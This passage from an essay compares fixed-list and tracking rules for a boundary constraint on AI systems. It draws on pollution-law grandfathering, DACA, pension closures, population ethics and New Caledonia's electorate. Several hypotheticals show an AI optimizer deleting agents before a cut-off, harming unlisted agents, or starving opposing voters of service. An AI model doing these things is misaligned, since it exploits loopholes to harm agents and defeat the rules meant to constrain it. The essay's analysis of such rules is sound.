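For their 2022 working paper, Bialek and colleagues collected records of 1,238 coal boilers from 1985 to 2017 and compared exempt boilers with others, controlling for age, size, location and other pollution rules. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have retired, presumably because they were older, so the controls are essential. Controls for age can't capture every improvement in technology, but the researchers argue that this probably makes their estimate of the effect on retirement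 too low. If newer boilers were more efficient, owners had an additional reason to retire the exempt ones.

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, studied the separate standards for new plants that followed the 1970 Act. He modelled an owner who decides each year whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or burn cleaner coal, and fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start, 87% of them were exempt. He then simulated two changes in policy:

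- **Ending the exemption in 1985:** owners replaced 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulphur dioxide emissions were about 60% lower than they would otherwise have been.
- **Keeping the exemption but making the standards 10% stricter:** owners replaced fewer exempt boilers, because the exemption had become more valuable.

These results come from a model, and even there the second change reduced emissions, because owners built fewer new coal boilers. But the effect on replacement is relevant to any snapshot rule, because a place on the list becomes more valuable as the treatment of those off it gets worse.

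Exemptions don't always have this effect. Heutel cites a study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing that found no significant difference in the age of equipment between states with and without grandfather clauses. For cars, the effect seems to have been temporary. Stavins describes research by Howard Gruenspecht on the stricter 1981 US emissions standards for new cars, which reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years because people kept older cars, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards.

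Stavins expects exemptions to do more harm where equipment lasts longer. A snapshot rule that covered software agents could be an extreme case, since a program can run indefinitely if someone maintains it.

### Repairs that keep an exemption alive

An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner modified it substantially and its emissions increased. Routine maintenance wasn't a modification, but the boundary was unclear, so regulators had to decide how much of a plant an owner could replace before it counted as new.

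Bialek and colleagues describe evidence from a court case that by the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Owners would normally have scrapped plants in that condition, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit. In 1999 the government began enforcement actions against several electricity companies, alleging that they had passed off major upgrades as maintenance.

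The rule could also discourage useful repairs. Stavins points out that improving a plant's fuel efficiency might make it worth running more often, which would raise its yearly emissions and could end its exemption. Some owners therefore had a reason to leave an inefficient plant as it was.

A company with a software agent on a protected list would face similar choices. It could rewrite the agent's code piece by piece rather than replace it with a new agent, which would have no protection. Or it might leave a serious flaw unrepaired for fear that the repaired version would count as a new agent.

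Keeping a person alive is a benefit, unlike keeping a dirty power plant running. The problem arises when someone keeps a listed agent running only for the advantages of its status. For example, if a listed program's boundary encloses 10 units of a server's memory, its owner might keep the program running when it barely works, just to hold on to the space.

In its guidance to states, NACAA, an association of American air-quality agencies, describes a proposed remedy for exempt power plants called a "birthday provision". An exempt plant would have to meet the standards for new plants once its originally planned lifetime ended. A similar rule might suit a right to memory, but it would be terrible for protection from violence, because people who lived longer than expected would lose that protection.

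In 1990 Congress adopted another remedy, a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. The market covered old plants too, so their earlier exemption had not given them a vested right to pollute for free. Existing plants received some free permits based on the fuel they burned from 1985 to 1987, and their owners kept receiving permits after a plant closed. Bialek and colleagues conclude that these permits probably didn't affect decisions to retire plants. A developer could similarly let a listed agent pass its memory to someone else when the agent shut down, so that nobody would need to keep it running just to hold that memory.

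### Acting before the cut-off

The free permits were also hard to manipulate, because by 1990 nobody could change how much fuel a plant had burned in 1985. When a cutoff date is announced in advance, people can still act to avoid the rule. Suppose a city announces in March that any building started after 31 December must have sprinklers, which cost $300,000. A developer who had planned to start the following June will start in December instead if rushing costs less than that.

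How many people rush depends partly on what they have to do to qualify. If a permit is enough, developers may apply for one even for buildings they don't expect to build. Requiring them to pour the foundations would probably limit the rush to those with serious plans. A government can also use an early deadline to encourage behaviour it wants. Stavins mentions federal rules on nitrogen oxides that set a less demanding standard for plants that complied early.

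New Source Review exempted large power-plant boilers whose construction had begun before 18 September 1978. A boiler could therefore count as existing even if it produced no electricity until the 1980s. Bialek and colleagues had to contact some power plants to find out whether construction of their boilers had begun before the cut-off. They doubt that many owners rushed to start construction in time, because the cut-off coincided with the introduction of the rule and coal boilers need years of planning. But they lacked the comprehensive data on construction dates needed to check this.

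Clay, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994*, found that electricity companies began preparing for regulation after a 1963 Act gave the federal government authority to control air pollution. Officials hardly used that authority, but the Act was a strong sign that regulation was coming. New plants began to have taller chimneys and more pollution equipment, and companies became less likely to build in counties with pollution monitors.

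To measure the effect of this preparation, Clay and colleagues collected data on nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the country. From 1972, regulators put pressure on plants in counties that failed to meet the new air-quality standards. Coal plants' productivity in those counties fell by 16% on average, with most of the loss at plants built before 1963. The estimated loss is smaller and no longer statistically significant if the data begin in the mid-1960s, when companies were already preparing.

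These companies adapted their plants to the coming rules instead of hurrying to build under the old ones. They probably did so because the county limits also applied to existing plants, so building early would not have exempted them. Their foresight also supports Kaplow's argument, since it suggests that large investors can plan for changes in the law.

Landowners have prepared for restrictions in more destructive ways. Clay and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, who found that forest owners in North Carolina cut their timber earlier if endangered woodpeckers lived nearby. The law would have restricted logging if the birds had moved in.

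The date therefore affects behaviour in two separate ways:

| Type of date | Incentive before the date | Incentive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Future date, announced in advance | Join the list, or keep others off it | Keep listed members in place if their status is valuable |
| Past date, announced without warning | None, unless people guess the date | Keep listed members in place if their status is valuable |

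Suppose a developer announces in March that an AI system will respect the boundaries of all agents that exist on 31 December. An optimizer could delete agents in November to keep them off the list of protected agents, unless a tracking rule protects them until the list closes, as in the scheme modelled on class gifts.

A past date removes that incentive, as it would for coherent extrapolated volition, but whoever chooses the date can first find out whom it will include. Oklahoma's politicians couldn't change who had been able to vote in 1866, but they could choose a year that included the voters they wanted.

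## How a population protected by a fixed list shrinks

However carefully a developer chooses the cut-off date, a fixed list can only get shorter afterwards. If a fraction d of the listed agents leaves each year, the fraction still there after t years is (1 − d)^t. If unlisted agents arrive at the same rate, the population stays the same size and its protected share falls equally fast. If the population grows by a fraction g each year, the protected share is

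((1 − d) / (1 + g))^t

The table uses a loss of 1% a year.

| Years since the list closed | Protected share, stable population | Protected share, population growing 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |

A constant death rate overstates how long people on the list survive, because human death rates rise with age. The formula leaves 30% of the list alive after 120 years, when practically everyone alive on launch day would be dead.

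Software agents might never leave the population, but newcomers can outnumber them much faster. If the population doubles every month, the original agents make up half of it after one month and one in 4,096 after a year, even if nobody deletes any of them. An actor bound by a snapshot rule could then break into 4,095 of every 4,096 agents without violating the rule.

Real lists also shrink for reasons other than death, as official figures for two closed groups show.

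### Childhood arrivals in the United States

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) covers some people who came to the United States as children and have no legal immigration status. It protects them from deportation for two years at a time and lets them apply for work permits. According to Forum Together's *Current Status of DACA*, applicants must have arrived before they were 16, been under 31 on 15 June 2012, and lived in the country continuously since 15 June 2007. Bruno's 2021 report for Congress, *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA)*, therefore calls the eligible population "finite". Nobody born after June 2007 can qualify, so by the end of 2026 the youngest possible recipient was 19.

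About 455,200 people had DACA at the end of March 2026. USAFacts' *How many DACA recipients are there?* reports that this is 35.2% below the May 2018 peak, which implies a peak of about 702,000. The number fell by roughly 4% a year from the peak until the end of 2024, by 7% in 2025, and by another 8% in the first three months of 2026.

Most of the early exits were at least partly voluntary. By July 2019, about 822,000 people had held DACA at some point. Bruno reports that 76,000 of them had left the list for a better status, permanent residence, mostly by marrying US citizens. Another 79,000 hadn't applied to renew, and the government had turned down 10,000 who did.

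These figures have no category for deaths, so anyone who died is presumably among those who didn't renew. Deaths are probably few. The average DACA recipient is 32, and if one or two in every thousand people of about that age die each year, between 500 and 1,000 recipients do.

The recent losses are mostly due to delay. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs DACA, approved 53,855 renewals in the six months to March 2026, down from nearly 145,000 in the same months a year earlier. Forum Together counts 120,000 people still waiting. The Bulwark's *Is the Trump Administration Slow-Walking DACA to Death?* reports that applications held steady in late 2025 while decisions fell by nearly 45%. Politico's *DACA renewal delays fuel worries Trump is quietly undermining 'Dreamers'* describes a study by TheDream.US, a scholarship charity, which found that USCIS had not denied the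 applications it processed.

By October 2026 the median wait for a DACA renewal was seven months, according to CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs* (2026). The government attributes the delays to enhanced screening. Whatever the motive, a person whose two-year protection expires during the wait can't work legally and can be deported.

Some of these people will return to the list when USCIS reaches their applications. But anyone who lets the status lapse for more than a year before reapplying has to file as a first-time applicant, and the courts have blocked USCIS from processing those applications. The programme has been largely closed to newcomers since October 2017, apart from a short reopening after December 2020. The closure excludes many people who meet every date in the rule but were under 15, the minimum age for applying, when it began.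 An appeals court decision of January 2025 could let them in, but by July 2026 the trial judge had not put it into effect.

Deportation accounts for very little of the decline. The number of recipients fell by about 38,000 in 2025. The American Immigration Council's *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA)* cites a government letter reporting 86 deportations of recipients between January and mid-November of that year, and FWD.us (2026), an advocacy group, puts the full-year figure at up to 174.

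A boundary constraint that required agents to renew their protection would be open to the same kind of loss. Whoever handled the renewals could shorten the list by working slowly, without repealing or breaking the rule. The snapshot reading has no renewals, and a developer has good reason not to add them.

### British pension schemes closed to new members

A defined-benefit pension pays a retired employee an income set by a formula, usually based on salary and years of service. Many British employers stopped offering these pensions to new staff but let existing members stay. Some later closed the scheme to accrual, so existing members keep what they have earned but can't earn any more.

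The Pension Protection Fund's *The Purple Book 2025* (2025) tracks private schemes through these stages. The Fund is a public body that compensates members if their employer fails and the scheme can't pay.

| Status of schemes | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new members | 43% | 4% |
| Closed to new members, but existing members still earn benefits | 44% | 18% |
| Closed to accrual | 12% | 73% |

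According to Actuarial Post's *PPF publishes 21st edition of The Purple Book*, only 3% of pension schemes were open by March 2026. Most of the rest were winding up.

Total membership fell from 14.0 million in 2006 to 8.4 million in 2026. That fall includes people who still have their pensions, because the Fund counts only schemes it protects, and a scheme leaves the count when an insurer takes over all its pensions. In the year to March 2025, 80 schemes left the count this way, and 22 entered the process for schemes whose employers had failed. The Fund's count of schemes doesn't show how many members died, but deaths must matter much more here than in DACA because 49% of members are already drawing their pensions.

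Members also leave by choice, for example by transferring their pension's value to another scheme. If they only change jobs, they usually become deferred members, who build up no further benefits but will still get a pension. Closing a scheme to accrual makes everyone still building up benefits a deferred member at once, whether they want it or not.

The number of active members, who are still earning benefits, is therefore a better measure of how the original arrangement has shrunk. It fell from 3.6 million in 2006 to about 660,000 in 2025, roughly 8.5% a year. Of the 2025 total, 461,000 were in schemes that still admitted new members, and only 199,300 were in schemes that had closed to newcomers but let existing members keep earning benefits. By contrast, The Pensions Regulator's *Occupational defined benefit landscape in the UK 2025* (2025) counts 7.4 million active memberships in public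 service schemes, which continue to enrol new staff.

### Whether a smaller group is easier to abandon

If a listed group loses 1% of its members a year in a stable population, it becomes a minority in year 69. From then on, the unlisted agents could outvote it, and they might want to, since the listed agents may occupy land or memory that others want. Buying out the listed agents also becomes cheaper, because fewer of them need compensation.

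But repealing the protection also gains less as the list shrinks. If each listed agent's boundary encloses 10 units of memory, removing the protection from 100 agents frees 1,000 units, while removing it from the last 37 frees only 370. Abandoning a small group harms few agents but also frees little memory, so the group's size alone doesn't determine whether its rule will survive.

The pension figures are some evidence that excluding newcomers leads to excluding existing members too. In 2006, 87% of schemes still let existing members earn benefits, and half of those had already closed to newcomers. By 2025, 22% of schemes still let existing members earn benefits. Once an employer stops enrolling new staff, fewer of its workers each year would lose anything if it also stopped existing members from earning benefits. However, rising life expectancy and years of low interest rates made these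 pensions expensive, so employers might have taken that step even if they had kept enrolling new staff.

Pensions that members had already earned have fared much better. The Pension Schemes Act 2026 even improved some of them, by requiring the Pension Protection Fund to raise compensation for pensions earned before 1997 in line with inflation, up to 2.5% a year. The members who benefit are a small group that can't grow, because nobody can now begin earning a pension for work done before 1997.

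DACA is weaker evidence that a shrinking group loses political weight, because hostile policy seems to have caused the shrinkage rather than followed from it. DACA recipients can't vote in federal elections, and the first Trump administration tried to end the programme in 2017, when it was near its peak. The Supreme Court blocked that attempt in 2020 because the government had not given adequate reasons or followed the proper procedure. Migration Policy Institute's *Millions of Previously Protected U.S. Immigrants Have Been Exposed to Deportation* (2026) confirms that DACA was still in place in November 2026, although the protection had weakened. In April an immigration appeals board had ruled that having DACA does not by itself stop deportation proceedings, even if the government can't deport recipients while their status lasts.

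Insiders may also give up newcomers' interests to protect their own. A two-tier wage contract pays new employees less than existing ones for similar work. In 2007 the United Auto Workers union agreed with the three Detroit carmakers that new employees in some jobs would start at about $14 an hour, roughly half of what existing workers earned. These future employees had no vote on the contract because the companies hadn't hired them yet. The lower tier grew as older workers retired. After a strike in 2023, the union won contracts that ended many of the tiers and cut the time to reach the top wage from eight years to three.

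Those in the lower tier don't always feel cheated. Peter Cappelli and Peter Sherer surveyed employees of an American airline for *Assessing Worker Attitudes under a Two-Tier Wage Plan* (1990) and found that those on the lower scale were more satisfied with their pay than those on the higher one, apparently because they compared it with what they could earn elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that has never had protection might not miss it. I don't think its contentment would show that the arrangement was fair, especially if its designer could also choose what it was content with.

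Car workers eventually changed their contract because the lower tier could vote and strike. Unlisted agents under a snapshot rule may have no such power, and the actor could rewrite the ones that objected. Listed agents negotiating with a powerful AI system would be tempted, as the union was in 2007, to protect themselves at the expense of those who come later, but the system would have much less reason to renegotiate afterward.

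### Whether those left off the list have a complaint

Someone defending the snapshot reading could reply that the developer took nothing from later agents, since they didn't exist when the developer issued the rule. Person-affecting views in population ethics seem to support this. They hold, roughly, that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, but they disagree about who counts:

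- **Presentism:** only those who exist when someone makes the choice. (This is a moral view, separate from the presentist quantifiers of temporal logic.)
- **Necessitarianism:** only those who will exist whichever option the chooser takes.
- **Actualism:** only those who in fact exist at some time, whether past, present or future.

Suppose a developer issues a snapshot rule in 2026, Noor is born in 2040, and in 2060 the AI system considers crossing her boundary. In 2026, presentism gives Noor no weight. Necessitarianism also gives her none if the choice of rule could affect whether she is born. Actualism counts her from the start because she will exist.

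By 2060 Noor counts on all three views, because she exists and nothing the system does next can change that. So presentism and necessitarianism might excuse the developer for leaving her off the list, but not the system for harming her. Someone who applies presentism anew at each decision will protect whoever exists at the time, as the tracking reading requires.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and any large policy eventually changes who meets whom and when. Applied to Noor, the argument runs as follows:

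1. If the developer had chosen a tracking rule, history would have gone differently and Noor would never have been born.
2. Her life is worth living, even without protection.
3. An act harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. The choice of a snapshot rule therefore didn't harm Noor.

Parfit thought a bad policy was equally objectionable whether it affected the same people or brought different people into existence, and he looked for a principle that would explain why.

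Even if we accept all four steps, they apply only to the choice of rule. If the system leaves Noor alone in 2060, she will still exist and be better off, so by the third step crossing her boundary harms her. Once successors exist, an actor can wrong them just as it can wrong anyone else.

The third step is also doubtful, at least as an account of when someone has a complaint. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward imagines an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him. Someone whose right was violated can have a complaint even if the violation didn't leave them worse off overall.

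The argument is stronger when an agent owes its existence directly to its lack of protection. Suppose a company will start a software agent, D, only if it may rewrite D's memory whenever it likes. Under a tracking rule, the company would never start D. If D's life is worth living, the company can say that D has gained from the snapshot rule. Gregory Kavka described a human parallel in 1982, in which a couple accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed, yet few people would deny that it has a complaint against its owner.

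The company is right that a tracking rule would prevent some worthwhile lives. But on a person-affecting view, never starting D does not harm D, because there is then nobody for whom things have gone worse. Once D is running, the company can harm it, but can always leave its memory alone.

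## Electorates and the power to change who counts

A population could decide by vote whom a boundary constraint protects, but somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem, where "boundary" means the line around the electorate, not the layer around an agent. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost completely neglected the problem, and Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve it.

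Suppose an island has 600 long-standing residents and 500 newcomers, and the question is whether newcomers may vote. Residents oppose the idea by 400 to 200 and all the newcomers favour it, so it fails if only residents vote and passes by 700 to 400 if everyone does. Either electorate would therefore vote to keep its own membership, and holding a preliminary vote to choose between them would require deciding who could take part in that vote.

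### Who should have a say

Many theories of democracy, as Fung and Gray observe, presume a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Two principles try to do without that assumption:

- **All-affected:** everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
- **All-subjected:** everyone whom a decision binds should have a say in it.

If a country dams a river, it may ruin farmers across the border who aren't bound by its laws. Only the all-affected principle gives those farmers a say. The all-subjected principle, read literally, has the odd result that only the AI system could vote on a boundary constraint, because it is the only actor the constraint binds.

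The all-affected principle has a different difficulty, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a town must build an airport in the north or the south, and the airport will disturb only the people who live near it. Whichever site the town chooses, only the people near that site should have voted, and they would have chosen the other one.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political theorist Robert Goodin escapes the circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives practically everyone in the world a vote on practically everything. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) accepts that an ideal democracy could give the vote to anyone, but argues that it should still limit which matters people vote on. A strict boundary constraint could be one of those limits, since it removes some ways of treating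 people from the agenda.

Even Goodin's wide electorate may leave out later generations. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, presumably because our choices change who those people will be. The all-affected principle then doesn't require us to include them. Like the non-identity argument about Noor, this argument doesn't cover an actor that is still running when the later people are alive.

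Others look for a smaller electorate. Gustaf Arrhenius separates democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal. The regress arises only if a vote has to settle everything, and an ideal can specify who should have influence without a vote. He would also give people more influence the more they have at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this kind of weighting with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, under which everyone has the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. Arrhenius's distinction answers the logical objection, but somebody still has to judge how much each person has at stake, and the people on the island would probably disagree about that too.

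David Miller argues that democracy works well only among people who trust one another and expect to go on living together, so inclusion has to be weighed against those conditions. Sarah Song argues that the electorate should be the members of a state, because states secure the rights and the solidarity that political equality requires. Both arguments give good reasons for a stable electorate, but they start from groups that already exist, and in most states the representatives of existing voters write the law on who may join.

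### Driving opponents away

An officeholder can also change the electorate without changing the law. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) names one way of doing this after James Michael Curley, four-time mayor of Boston in the first half of the twentieth century. Curley's support came from poor Irish Bostonians, and he spent heavily on their neighbourhoods. He insulted the richer Anglo-Saxon Protestants in speeches and neglected their neighbourhoods. Many of them moved to the suburbs, where they could no longer vote against him.

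In the model, a mayor taxes each member of the opposing group and passes the money to the mayor's own group, but some of it goes to waste. Voters prefer candidates from their own group and also respond to how the mayor has treated them. Let r be the number of people in the opposing group for each person in the mayor's group. If voters' personal tastes have a uniform distribution, a small tax raises the mayor's expected share of the vote when

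−r′ · v / (r(1 + r)) > (1 − s) · m / (2(1 − c))

Here r′ is the rate at which r changes as the tax rises from zero, and it is negative because the tax makes opponents leave. The variable v is the strength of group loyalty, s is the fraction of the tax that reaches the mayor's group, m measures how strongly past policies sway voters, and c is the chance that the challenger belongs to the mayor's own group. The left side is the gain from a changed electorate, and the right side is the support the mayor loses through waste.

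Suppose each group has 50,000 voters, and the mayor gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second, exactly half the total. A wasteful tax then drives out 20,000 voters from the second group and annoys everyone who stays, so support falls to 68% in the first group and 25% in the second. The mayor now gets 41,500 of 80,000 votes, or 52%, despite having 8,500 fewer supporters.

Under the Curley effect, bad government is more attractive to leaders when they plan far ahead and residents can easily leave, because a leader gains only if residents do leave and he stays in politics long enough to benefit. Economists often expect these same two conditions to make bad government rarer.

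Glaeser and Shleifer describe three cases. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, against 63.9% for the United States. In Detroit, Coleman Young won the 1973 election for mayor by four percentage points in a vote that split along racial lines. He later cut the police force by a fifth and supported higher income taxes. Between 1970 and 1990 the city lost 32% of its people, and the Black share of the population rose from 43.7% to 75.7%. Young's later wins were all by wider margins. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe lost a referendum in 2000 on a proposal that many white farmers had opposed. Armed groups with links to his party then seized about 1,500 white-owned farms, and thousands of white people left.

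Mugabe's intentions are the clearest, because he said publicly that the government could help white people by "showing them the exit". Detroit is much weaker evidence, because Young always claimed to support integration, and Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that suburban growth, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility to Young also drove people away. Three chosen cases can't show how common the strategy is. Glaeser and Shleifer conjecture that mayors of New York didn't use it because the city's size, 303 square miles against Boston's 48, made it harder for people to move out and still commute.

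The model also predicts that the strategy fails against challengers from the leader's own group, because the right side of the inequality grows without bound as c approaches 1. Curley did lose to Irish-American rivals in 1937 and 1949, when few Protestant voters remained for him to drive away.

An optimizer that needed the approval of a majority of the agents on a server could copy Curley by giving slow service to agents that voted against it until they moved elsewhere. This would cross nobody's boundary if withholding resources doesn't count as a crossing. Freezing the electorate would remove the incentive to drive opponents out, if agents kept their votes after they left. But the server's policies would then depend partly on agents that no longer lived with the results.

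### Why a club may refuse members it would like

People who already have a vote may also keep others out, even when admitting them would help everyone concerned. Suppose Ida is the only member of a club, Jon is not a member, and any one member can admit a newcomer. The table shows how much Ida and Jon value each possible set of members.

| Members | Ida | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 5 | 0 |
| Ida and Jon | 7 | 7 |
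| Ida, Jon and Kim | 3 | 8 |

Ida is the only member of a club and would like Jon to join. But once Jon is a member, he will admit Kim, and Ida will be worse off than she was alone. She therefore turns Jon away, although both of them would prefer a club of two to the present one. Jon could promise not to admit Kim, but he would have a reason to break that promise as soon as he joined.

The result changes if there is a fourth person, Leo, whom Kim would admit and whom Jon dislikes so much that a club of four is worth only 2 to him. Jon will no longer admit Kim, because the club of three would then admit Leo. This makes the club of two stable, so Ida can safely admit Jon.

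Several economists have developed this reasoning. Kevin Roberts studied clubs that decide by majority, where admitting new members can change who holds the middle position and so decides the next vote. Salvador Barberà, Michael Maschler and Jonathan Shalev used the rule in the example, that one supporter is enough to admit a candidate, and found that members may delay admitting friends and even vote for people they dislike. In 2012 Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proved general results for groups whose present decisions determine who has power later. Such groups often resist changes that would make them better off because they fear the further changes that would follow.

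Existing agents may therefore refuse to protect a new kind of software agent, even one whose work they would welcome, if protection comes with a vote on whom to protect next. A developer can protect the new agents without giving them that vote. The existing agents then have less to fear, but the new agents depend on others to keep their protection in place.

### New Caledonia's frozen electorate

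People moving in can also change an electorate, which was the fear in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific. The indigenous Kanak people make up about two-fifths of the population, and many want independence. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended mass immigration from France to stop a nationalist movement from gaining ground. After violent conflict in the 1980s, the Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave the territory more self-government and promised votes on independence. It also restricted who could vote for the provincial assemblies and the territory's Congress.

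A report to the French National Assembly, Gosselin (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs*, sets out the three ways onto the provincial list before the latest reform:

- People could join if they met the conditions for voting in the referendum on the Accord on 8 November 1998, which required residence since 1988.
- People on the "annex table", a register of voters who didn't qualify for that referendum, could join after ten years in the territory.
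- People who turned 18 after October 1998 could join if they had already lived there for ten years by 1998, or if a parent qualified for the referendum. They could also join if a parent was on the annex table and they themselves had lived there for ten years.

The annex table caused the same kind of dispute as the word "now" in *Carcieri*. Officials update the table every year, so the law could mean either the 1998 version or the current one. If it meant the current one, anyone from France could vote after ten years of residence. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs* (Canayer, 2026), a report to the French Senate, explains that the Constitutional Council chose this "sliding" reading in 1999. The Council reasoned that it should prefer whichever reading departed less from constitutional principles such as equal suffrage. In 2007 Parliament overruled the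 Council by writing the 1998 table into the constitution. Since then, nobody who arrived after the referendum has been able to join the electorate through residence, however long they stay.

In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint from a Frenchman who had moved to New Caledonia in 1995 and could not vote for its Congress. The court found no violation of the right to free elections because the territory's history and transitional status justified the ten-year residence requirement. The judgment came two years before the freeze, so it supports a long wait much better than exclusion for life.

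The frozen list has not shrunk as DACA has, because voters' children kept joining it. It dipped slightly in 2022 and 2026 but grew by about 2% a year on average, according to Gosselin's figures. The number of excluded voters grew faster.

| Year | Provincial list | Excluded voters | Excluded share of all registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 108,441 | 8,738 | 7.5% |
| 2007 | 126,829 | 18,957 | 13.0% |
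| 2017 | 160,362 | 28,419 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 167,678 | 41,660 | 19.9% |
| 2026 | 181,188 | 37,492 | 17.1% |

The freeze explains only part of this increase. Much of the jump in 2018 came from a campaign that automatically registered people already living there before the first independence referendum. The share fell after 2024, when many residents left.

Almost a third of the excluded voters in 2026 had been born in New Caledonia, and 4,145 of those had Kanak customary civil status. One likely reason is that the rule for children seems to cover only one generation. Someone born in 1985 was too young for the 1998 referendum but could join the list later as a long-standing resident. That person's child, born in 2007, has a parent on the list but may have no parent who qualified for the referendum. The overseas minister warned the National Assembly's law committee that the electorate could gradually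 disappear as time passed, which she said nobody had intended.

In 2024 the government tried to return to a sliding electorate. Its constitutional bill would have admitted everyone born in the territory and any French citizen who had lived there for ten unbroken years. Riots broke out on 13 May, while the National Assembly was debating the bill, and the Assembly passed it the next day. Fourteen people died in the unrest, and the government abandoned the bill. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak deputy, later told an Assembly committee that the bill had triggered the uprising, but that an agreement to open the electorate was possible.

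A broader settlement would have created a Caledonian nationality, open to some residents after ten years, and given its holders the right to vote in provincial elections. The Senate approved it in February 2026, but the National Assembly rejected it in April. Parliament had already postponed the provincial elections three times, and the Constitutional Council had ruled out any date after 28 June.

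Parliament therefore passed a much smaller change in three days in May 2026, adding about 10,500 voters born in New Caledonia. The territory's Congress supported the change by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The main pro-independence group voted against because it wanted any change to be part of an overall agreement. The group most strongly in favour of staying French abstained because the law left out voters' spouses. The government estimated that including spouses would add at most 1,800 people, but one politician who personally supported the idea told Canayer that it risked a new insurrection.

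The dispute over the annex table almost returned in the new law. The first draft admitted people born in the territory who were on the annex table. Since the constitution had frozen that table in 1998, a court might have decided that the law admitted hardly anyone. The Senate replaced the reference to the annex table with one to the general electoral roll.

The Constitutional Council cleared the law on 28 May, as Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie : où les 10 575 natifs vont-ils voter* (2026) reports. The final list had 192,584 names, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026). The elections took place on 28 June, with about 27,000 registered voters, or 12%, still excluded.

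The electorate now combines the two readings. It tracks people born in the territory, who can join at 18 regardless of when their parents arrived, but it is still frozen for people who moved there after 1998. Like Oklahoma's grandfather clause, the freeze ties the vote to an old date and to ancestry, though its purpose is to protect the political weight of a colonised people. That is a serious reason to prevent a government from changing the electorate through migration, but it hardly justifies excluding someone who was born there.

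The parties also shared Ida's worry. The winners of the June elections would take part in talks on the territory's future, including who may vote next time, so admitting even a small group could affect every later decision about membership. The French Parliament had the final word, rather than the old electorate or the new one, which avoided the regress but left the choice with the former colonial power.

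### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

A digital mind might be able to change an electorate on the morning of a vote by copying itself, whereas migration takes decades. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that if people could duplicate themselves, elections would depend on who was willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". Certifying identities, the usual defence against someone using many fake identities (a Sybil attack), wouldn't help, because every copy might be a real mind.

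They suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share one vote with them. In the earlier example, one of four agents makes six copies of itself and so controls seven of ten votes. With a shared vote, each of the seven has one-seventh of a vote and together they have one vote of four, so copying brings no electoral advantage.

This works well for exact copies on the day they appear, but less well as time passes. After 20 years the seven may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each will still have a seventh of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They argue that unequal rules can be acceptable if we would accept them for humans with the same powers of reproduction. That may justify a shared vote at first, but it is harder to see why the copies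 should share one permanently.

An agent could also get around a rule about copies by creating new minds that are not duplicates of anyone but hold its political opinions. Shulman and Bostrom consider two broader limits on reproduction, mainly to protect welfare budgets. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or a government might ration permits to reproduce. Either would slow the creation of new voters of every kind. However, a bond would do little to stop a rich agent, and somebody would have to decide who gets the permits.

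Even without manipulation, digital minds might come to outnumber humans so heavily that ordinary democratic principles would give them control of taxes, welfare payments and property law. An equal basic income could then fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both groups well. If digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans might live comfortably on 0.01% of its resources.

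The compromise would be hard to sustain. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it. That would shape the electorate more thoroughly than anything Curley attempted, and they ask whether it is wrong to design voters to consent. Without some such guarantee, though, humans would be in Ida's position. They might refuse to give digital minds any vote, even if both groups would gain from sharing power, because they could not rely on later majorities to keep the compromise.

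## Protection that passes to descendants and continuers

A population that distrusts newcomers may still want to protect its own children and copies. A lineage rule does this by covering an original list of agents and anything that stands in a stated relation to them. If R(a, x) means that x descends from a or continues a, the protected set is

P_t = { x in A_t : x is in A_0, or R(a, x) for some a in A_0 }

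Oklahoma's exemption for descendants of 1866 voters worked this way, and so in part did New Caledonia's frozen electorate.

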